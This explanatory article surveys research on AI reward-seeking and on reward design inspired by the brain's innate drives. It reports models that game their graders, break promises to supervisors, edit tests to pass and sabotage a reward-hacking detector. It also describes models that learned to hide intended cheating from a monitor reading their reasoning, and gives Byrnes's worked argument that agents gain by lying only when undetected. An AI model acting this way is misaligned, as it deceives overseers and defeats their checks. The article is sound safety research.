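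Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, therefore changed what the models believed. They used *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that all take some claim for granted. Each set of about 4,600 documents described the preferences of one party, such as the automatic grader or OpenAI's leadership. The documents never described AI models acting on these preferences, so that a model could not simply imitate that behavior.

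Changing one belief at a time proved misleading, because a model could infer other beliefs from the one that changed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law. A model might likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

The solution was to train two copies with opposite beliefs. One copy learns that the grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) while users like ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. The measure is

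gap = [comprehension rate when the grader likes them and users don't] − [comprehension rate when users like them and the grader doesn't]

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points between the grader and users. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

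The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without safety training. For each checkpoint the researchers made 36 fine-tuned models, covering three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions of belief. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the grader was paired with users, the leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed documents better, those gaps would probably have grown too.

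The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. It is consistent with earlier work on OpenAI's alignment research blog, where Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya found that explicit reasoning about graders increased over the same run.

### Promises that depended on the grader

The choice of quotation marks or loops is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its coding task.

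| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. A rate of 87% means odds of 87 to 13, or 6.7, and a rate of 9% means odds of about 0.1. The researchers use the logarithm of the odds for their style tests, because a percentage near 0 can't fall much further and one near 100 can't rise much further.

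The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to this 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. It largely stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts, and the same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks, where both learned to cheat by editing the tests that graded them. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. These figures cover only the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks, but results for the other style choices and tests mostly went in the same direction.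 The models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests, since the documents never mentioned doing so.

### Pleasing the grader and wanting reward

A model could please its grader because it values reward, or because it wants to avoid modification so that it can pursue some other aim later. The experiment cannot show which motive a model has. Schoen, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, thinks current models mostly seek reward or the grader's approval, but warns that a model with a real long-term goal could behave exactly the same way.

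The experiment also doesn't establish that o3 was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The model that broke its promise got its reward by finishing the task, so it never had to choose between reward and the task. A different transcript comes closer to showing this. A user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint gave an even number. The researchers chose this example because it was clear, but in their tests of this general kind, two o3 checkpoints acted to satisfy the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts.

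Direct tampering with the reward signal seems much rarer. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious ways to game its instructions, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward code. The model rewrote the code in well under 1% of trials.

Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Some of that reward must therefore have depended on this representation.

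The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that the public used. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, though a fault in the documents would not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints.

A first replication attempt, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reward training, and found no such effect. Perhaps Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues, who needed many revisions to get reliable results, warn that a negative result on a new model could just mean that the implanted beliefs did not take hold.

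### Why varied training might favour it

*Physics of RL*, an essay on a simple mathematical model, asks when reward-seeking should spread. Let p be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about its grader, R₁ the average reward of those attempts and R₀ the average reward of the others. In the simplest version of policy-gradient learning, each update changes the log-odds of p in proportion to

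p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

Suppose reasoning about the grader earns an extra 0.02 reward per attempt. The product p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀) is about 0.0002 when p is 1% and 0.005 when p is 50%, so the habit spreads about 25 times as fast at 50%. While the habit is still rare, the model may learn to earn full reward without it, which would reduce R₁ − R₀ to 0 and stop the habit from spreading.

*Physics of RL* adds that lessons from one environment partly carry over to others. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reasoning about the grader carries over at 30% strength and tricks for a particular task at 5%. Training on N environments then multiplies the learning that reaches each one by 1 + 0.3(N − 1) for grader reasoning and 1 + 0.05(N − 1) for the tricks.

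| Environments | Multiplier for grader reasoning | Multiplier for task tricks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1.45 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 5.95 | 5.2 |

If total training is fixed, each environment gets a smaller share, but this shrinks both multipliers by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking needed more environments to take over when it was rarer at the start.

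The simulations assume that reward-seeking helps on average, that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and that getting better at a task doesn't improve attempts that involve reasoning about the grader. The results depend heavily on the first assumption. One reader also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks without being reward-seeking. The same is true of trying to do what the user wants. Training on varied tasks favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it favours pleasing the grader over serving the user only when the grading has errors.

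Turner anticipated part of this in 2022. If an agent is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks can strengthen its thoughts about reward, but each task strengthens its own skills only in its own setting. Turner added that the training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a more formal treatment in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Apollo Research published on 3 December 2026. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training set-ups. It is meant to give researchers common measurements for comparing and testing arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. These measurements could test the argument that varied training favours reward-seeking.

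The traits in question need not be goals. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models by their *cognitive patterns*, meaning computations that influence a model's actions and gain or lose influence in training. A model could then have a pattern of reasoning about graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation.

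### When cheating spreads

Rewarding one kind of behaviour can also change others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where such cheating earned reward.

At about the point when the model learned to cheat on unit tests, it also began to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

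The researchers prevented most of this by adding a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated at almost every opportunity, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat against instructions tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, and that cheating with permission no longer implied anything about its character.

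This supports Turner's view that a reward function does not determine an agent's goals, because the cheating earned the same reward under both instructions but the resulting models differed greatly. The remedy is only partial. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which it still led to unwanted behaviour.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Their model cheated on programming tasks and often wrote that it meant to. The researchers had a second model read this reasoning, and they lowered the first model's reward when the second found signs of cheating. After enough of this training, the first model still cheated often but no longer wrote about its intention.

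The penalty depended on what the model wrote. A model can avoid such a penalty if it stops cheating or stops writing about cheating, and training strengthens whichever it does. The model does not have to intend to hide anything.

A reward for good behaviour has the same weakness. Byrnes points out that if the reward depends only on outward behaviour, the learner can't tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. Some researchers therefore want rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts. Such a reward would also shape only the thoughts it could detect. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, a model penalised for writing down its intent to cheat learned to leave that intent out of its written reasoning and still cheated.

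## What innate drives suggest for the design of machine motives

Rewards shape people too, yet most people do not pretend to be friendly while waiting for a safe moment to rob their neighbours. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the rewards that the human brain generates for itself explain this. If researchers understood those rewards, they might be able to write similar ones for machines.

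### A part that learns and a part that steers

*Two Subsystems* (revised 2026), a chapter of Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, divides the brain by whether a region "learns from scratch", meaning that its output is useless early in life and improves only with experience. Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to this *learning subsystem*, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *steering subsystem*. It contains rules fixed by evolution, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem. Because these rewards differ between species, similar learning methods can produce a squirrel that buries nuts and a person who seeks status.

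The division would explain why mammals have two visual systems. Mice apparently have an innate circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead, as a diving bird would. The genome can build such a detector in the brainstem but not in the visual cortex, because cortical neurons acquire their roles through experience, and no gene can specify in advance which of them will respond to birds.

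A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires feels ashamed, even though no innate circuit contains the concept of a scientist. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of "thought assessors", each of which learns to predict one innate reaction, as Adam Marblestone describes in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. For example, babies laugh when something mildly alarming, such as tickling, happens in a safe setting. One assessor learns which patterns of thought come before laughter. Years later, a joke that produces similar patterns can set off the same innate reaction.

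The best evidence for the division comes from counting cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares regions of the mouse brain using atlases that classify neurons by which genes are active. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby deep regions have the most types. Larger learning regions mostly have more neurons of the same types, while larger steering regions have more types. We would expect this pattern if the learning regions ran a few general learning methods and the steering regions stored many separate rules for functions such as swallowing and thirst.

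Chen and Macosko also cite experiments in which stimulating particular cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous, and case reports of people who felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. But they credit Byrnes with the theory, so they did not arrive at it independently. A region full of reflexes would also need many cell types even if it supplied no rewards.

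Marblestone adds evidence that animals can compute elaborate rewards internally. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to whether each note it sings comes closer to that memory. These responses weaken when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain region where the flies learn associations. This evidence does not establish that thought assessors exist, and Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated. Byrnes writes in *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* that his examples illustrate the kind of algorithm to look for and are not accurate descriptions.

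### Why punishing lies may teach concealment

Byrnes complains that a typical reinforcement learning textbook devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the other 300 pages to maximising it. He wants reward function design to become its own research field, because he thinks almost all existing rewards share a fault.

That fault is why Byrnes says a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught. In *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025), he uses "behaviorist" for rewards that depend only on an agent's outward actions and the state of the world. He argues that a capable agent trained on them will eventually act cooperative while looking for chances to escape control.

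Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to lie, and its supervisors would detect the lie in 90 of them. The agent receives a reward of 1 for an undetected lie, −5 for a detected lie, and 0 for honesty.

| Agent's rule | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always lie | −440 |
| Never lie | 0 |
| Lie only when nobody will detect it | +10 |

Raising the penalty from 5 to 500 makes no difference to the last two rows. An agent does best by staying honest if it can't predict which lies its supervisors will detect, and by lying selectively if it can. The problem therefore gets worse as agents become more capable.

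One possible remedy is to set traps, in which the agent seems unobserved but isn't. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they would change what the agent wants. Similarly, a prisoner whom the guards have repeatedly caught and punished learns which escape routes fail, but he will still walk out if a riot leaves the front door open and the guards gone.

Another hope is that training will produce the rule "be honest" because it is simpler than "be honest unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that game-playing programs already learn such exceptions, such as that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. A preference for simplicity can break a tie between two rules that earn the same reward, but in the table the rule with the exception earns more.

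The argument concerns what the reward favours, but training does not always find the policy with the highest reward. After readers objected, Byrnes put less weight on his claim that training would lead smoothly from small evasions to serious scheming.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes thinks that human social rewards avoid this fault because they depend partly on what a person is thinking. In his simplest example, from *Reward Function Design*, people dislike both seeing a big spider and knowing that one is nearby but out of sight. An innate visual detector can respond only to the visible spider.

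Suppose seeing a spider gives a reward of −1. Because knowing that the spider is hidden is similar to seeing it, the brain at first gives the hidden spider a value of −0.8. If the actual reward is 0 whenever the spider is out of sight, and nothing else happens, ten experiences with a learning rate of 0.3 shrink that value to −0.02. A person would then learn to deal with spiders by closing her eyes. For the dislike to last, the thought of the hidden spider must itself produce a negative reward. Byrnes suggests that an assessor trained on visible spiders also responds to thoughts about hidden ones, and that the steering subsystem then issues an actual negative reward.

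Byrnes explains compassion in the same way. A "sympathy reward" makes the thought of a friend's suffering unpleasant, even when the friend is far away. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers his spouse a bubble tea in exchange for vaporising a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because thinking about the aliens would hurt. An AI rewarded only for its behaviour would not be penalised for that thought.

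Distant suffering never affects people physically, yet they don't learn to ignore it. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain has a learned detector for other people and updates it only when innate cues, such as faces and voices, indicate that someone is present. At other times the detector still works but its learning rate is zero, so it can't learn to stop responding to absent people.

An "approval reward" makes it pleasant to impress a friend, and slightly pleasant just to imagine doing so. Byrnes guesses that a person might get this small reward 10,000 times a day. He thinks it explains pride, such as the satisfaction of wearing the right jeans when nobody is looking. Pride rewards a person for what she is doing now, so it gives her less reason to deceive people for a distant result. But approval rewards can also give her the ordinary goal of impressing someone tomorrow, and deception may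 help her achieve it.

The account of approval is incomplete. A reader of *Social Drives 2* objected that approval can keep people punishing harmless offences, such as wearing unfashionable clothes, but can't explain why they started. Byrnes agreed that something else must come first and suggested that such customs begin for non-social reasons.

A reward that depends on an agent's thoughts is not necessarily safe. Curiosity bonuses, for example, depend on what happens inside the agent, and Byrnes thinks they make an AI's motives harder to control.

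### Fitting motives too closely or too loosely

The hidden spider also illustrates a wider trade-off. As an agent keeps learning, its values match its reward function more closely, including the function's mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, a close enough match could lead an agent to force people to give good ratings by kidnapping their families. Byrnes calls this "over-sculpting" the agent's desires.

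Ending learning early causes the opposite problem, "under-sculpting". The agent's values then depend on what it happened to experience first and how it extends those lessons to new situations. Reward hacking results when the agent's values fit the reward too closely, and goal misgeneralisation when they fit it too loosely, as in the robot that learned to head north-east.

Byrnes thinks that switching off all value learning after a fixed time is too crude. If he is right about compassion, the brain switches it off selectively. An engineer copying this would have to decide which experiences the agent may learn from, and Byrnes says he has no general solution.

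### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In the 2025 preprint "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton expect the next generation of agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead of human text. They propose that these agents take their rewards from measurements of the world, such as heart rates, exam results, profits and energy use.

The user would choose the goal. If she asked for help with her fitness, a neural network would combine her heart rate, sleep and step count into a training reward, which the agent would maximise. A second, slower process would use her feedback to find the combination that satisfied her most. Silver and Sutton argue that a small amount of human feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning this way.

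According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they also suggest that real-world agents could learn to notice unintended consequences, and that slow processes such as medical trials would limit reckless progress. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to train agents without human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

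Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, agrees that such agents are coming but objects to their rewards. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach her fitness tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for her Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding her satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to coerce or manipulate her. Silver said in a podcast that an agent that responded to human distress would stop before it covered the world in paperclips, though he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an agent could reduce the signs of distress in many ways without helping anyone.

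Byrnes thinks the second process doesn't solve this. Even if it could set the weights of 100 different signals, a better way of choosing between combinations wouldn't help if every combination is dangerous when a powerful agent pursues it. He admits that the proposal is brief and that he may have misread it.

Feedback can correct faults that the user notices. If her step count rises sharply but she feels no fitter, the process can give steps less weight. Byrnes accepts that developers have long fixed misbehaving agents by retraining them, but he expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and hide the behaviour that would prompt it. The dispute is therefore mainly about hidden faults, and neither side has tested its view on an agent that can hide them well.

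Rewarding the agent only for results within the next hour would reduce the danger, because long-term schemes would earn it no reward. But Byrnes, Silver and Sutton all think very capable agents will need long-term goals. Byrnes asks Silver and Sutton to write out a safe reward function, and concedes that he can't write one either.

### Building in concern for a partner

Yoshida and Man (2025) gave simple agents a social drive in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, which modelled an experiment where capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can eat food or pass it to a partner that cannot get food on its own. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent gets food. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

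The possessor earns reward by reducing its drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. Yoshida and Man varied whether it could observe the partner's energy and whether the partner's drive counted towards its own:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

| Condition | Observes partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
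| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the partner needs it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passes food more often when the partner is low |

These results follow almost directly from the reward. An agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of about 2.94. If only the partner is low, passing food reduces the combined drive by 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47. It also gives the possessor a 10% chance of becoming low itself, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. Counting only that step, passing food is worthwhile. Without the coupling, the possessor takes the same risk for no benefit, even if it can clearly observe the partner's hunger.

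Yoshida and Man conclude that helping requires an internal motivation for the other's well-being. In the food-sharing game, that conclusion depends on their choice of reward. A possessor that stays well fed has no drive left to reduce, so it loses nothing when its partner's starvation ends the episode. If it earned a fixed reward for every step it survived, it would have a selfish reason to keep the partner alive.

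The researchers repeated the experiment in two environments where agents move around. In one, both agents could carry food, and accidents occasionally left one unable to move until the other fed it. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for a stranded partner, but agents without the coupling did not, even though they might also need rescuing later.

In a further experiment, the possessor could no longer read its partner's energy directly. Each agent had a visible "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. Both agents used the same network, so the possessor could learn to decode expressions by practising on its own expression, then apply the decoder to its partner's. The table gives the average number of steps, over 20 runs, before the episode ended when the possessor had to move back and forth to deliver food. In the cognitive and full conditions, the possessor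 also received the decoded energy as an observation.

| Decoder | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy | Full empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 342 ± 36 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained | 295 ± 26 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,182 ± 791 |

In this environment an agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step and the episode ends at −1, so a partner that starts at its set point of 0 and never eats lasts 333 steps. The figures for cognitive empathy are about what one would expect if the possessor never fed the partner. Training the decoder clearly helped under full empathy, but under affective empathy the ranges with and without training overlap. Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained decoder to help at all and can't yet fully explain why it did.

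The possessor could change its partner's expression only by feeding the partner. A more capable agent might find a way to make a starving partner look contented, which would earn the same reward. The experiment also doesn't test Byrnes's theory. Its reward depends on the partner's condition or expression, not on the possessor's thoughts, so it is still a behaviour-only reward by his definition.

### Cruelty and indifference

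Human drives are an awkward model for a safe machine, since people with ordinary social instincts have kept slaves and committed massacres. Byrnes's theory allows for this. *Social Drives 1* covers sympathy "from compassion to dehumanization", according to its full title, and Byrnes attributes both compassion and spite to a single circuit that responds differently to friends and enemies. The approval reward that makes people follow good customs also makes them enjoy mocking a stranger's clothes.

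A reader's comment on the essay suggests that the division into friends and enemies is too simple. People can feel threatened by a close friend's success or feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier.

Byrnes wants to learn how the useful human drives work and leave out the rest. He thinks intelligence does not require kindness, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some social instincts but can still plan and reason well. He therefore expects an AI to lack kindness unless someone builds it in. But finding the right strength for each drive would take experiments, and an AI that behaved well in them might still behave differently elsewhere, for example by caring about other AIs but not about people.

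### Does the brain run reinforcement learning?

The brain's reward function may be of little use to engineers if the brain doesn't learn from rewards the way their agents do. Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether it does, partly because some define reinforcement learning more broadly than others. Some of the dopamine findings described earlier, such as action prediction errors that don't depend on reward, also fit poorly with the idea that the brain maximises a single number.

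His argument depends only on the weaker claim that innate signals shape what an animal comes to want. That claim is well supported for food, warmth and pain, but much less so for shame or loyalty. Even if researchers identified the human social rewards exactly, those rewards might produce different motives in a different learning algorithm.

Beren Millidge doubts that empathy needed a special reward to evolve. He argues that it arises naturally when a brain learns to predict rewards, because another person's pain resembles one's own. Byrnes replies in *Against Empathy-by-Default* that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. As in the spider example, someone else's injury causes the observer no physical pain, so the observer's distress should fade with experience unless some other reward maintains it.

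### Language models that imitate people

Language models acquire much of their behaviour before any reward training, by learning to predict human text. Byrnes stresses that this is very unlike human learning. When a model learns that the next letter is "a", it also learns to write "a". But people have to want to imitate someone. A teenager may take up skateboarding because a person he admires does it, and avoid it if a person he despises does.

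A model can pick up kind behaviour from text without any social drive, and Byrnes thinks the friendliness of language models is at least partly real. He expects the influence of that text to weaken as developers rely more on reward training, which is consistent with the growing tendency of OpenAI's o3 to please the grader. Marblestone accepts that Byrnes's model of the brain would contribute little to AI safety if developers can reach general intelligence mainly through text prediction.

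Chen and Macosko still liken language models to a greatly enlarged learning subsystem, with human feedback added afterwards in place of the many opposing drives that guide an animal. They suggest that the lack of such drives may be part of the alignment problem, but have not tested whether adding them would help.

### Can any fixed reward survive strong optimisation?

Evolution's rewards also have flaws that mislead animals and people. Caribou time their migration by day length, but climate change now makes the plants they eat grow earlier. People seek out refined sugar, addictive drugs and social media, which satisfy innate drives without serving the purposes those drives evolved for. Chen and Macosko conclude that a powerful learning system will inevitably exploit a misaligned reward.

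People sometimes resist, though. A comment on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton gives the example of a captured revolutionary who lets his captors torture him to death rather than reveal a secret, although talking would stop the pain. The commenter infers that some combination of ordinary learning methods must be able to produce an agent that, at least sometimes, refuses to hack its reward.

This is a reason to look for such a combination, but it doesn't show that the result would hold in a far more capable agent. A reward for good thoughts can also miss bad ones, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. Byrnes concedes that his pessimistic argument also applies to some rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts.

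A reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested that an agent should treat reward as evidence of what is valuable rather than as the valuable thing itself. Suppose an irreversible action is worth 10 if the reward signal is accurate and −100 if it is wrong. An agent that is 95% sure of the signal expects 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 and goes ahead. At 90%, it expects 9 − 10 = −1 and holds back. Byrnes replied that a reward is whatever function fills the reward slot in the learning algorithm. Whether a trained agent treats it as evidence, pursues it or ignores it depends on how the algorithm works.
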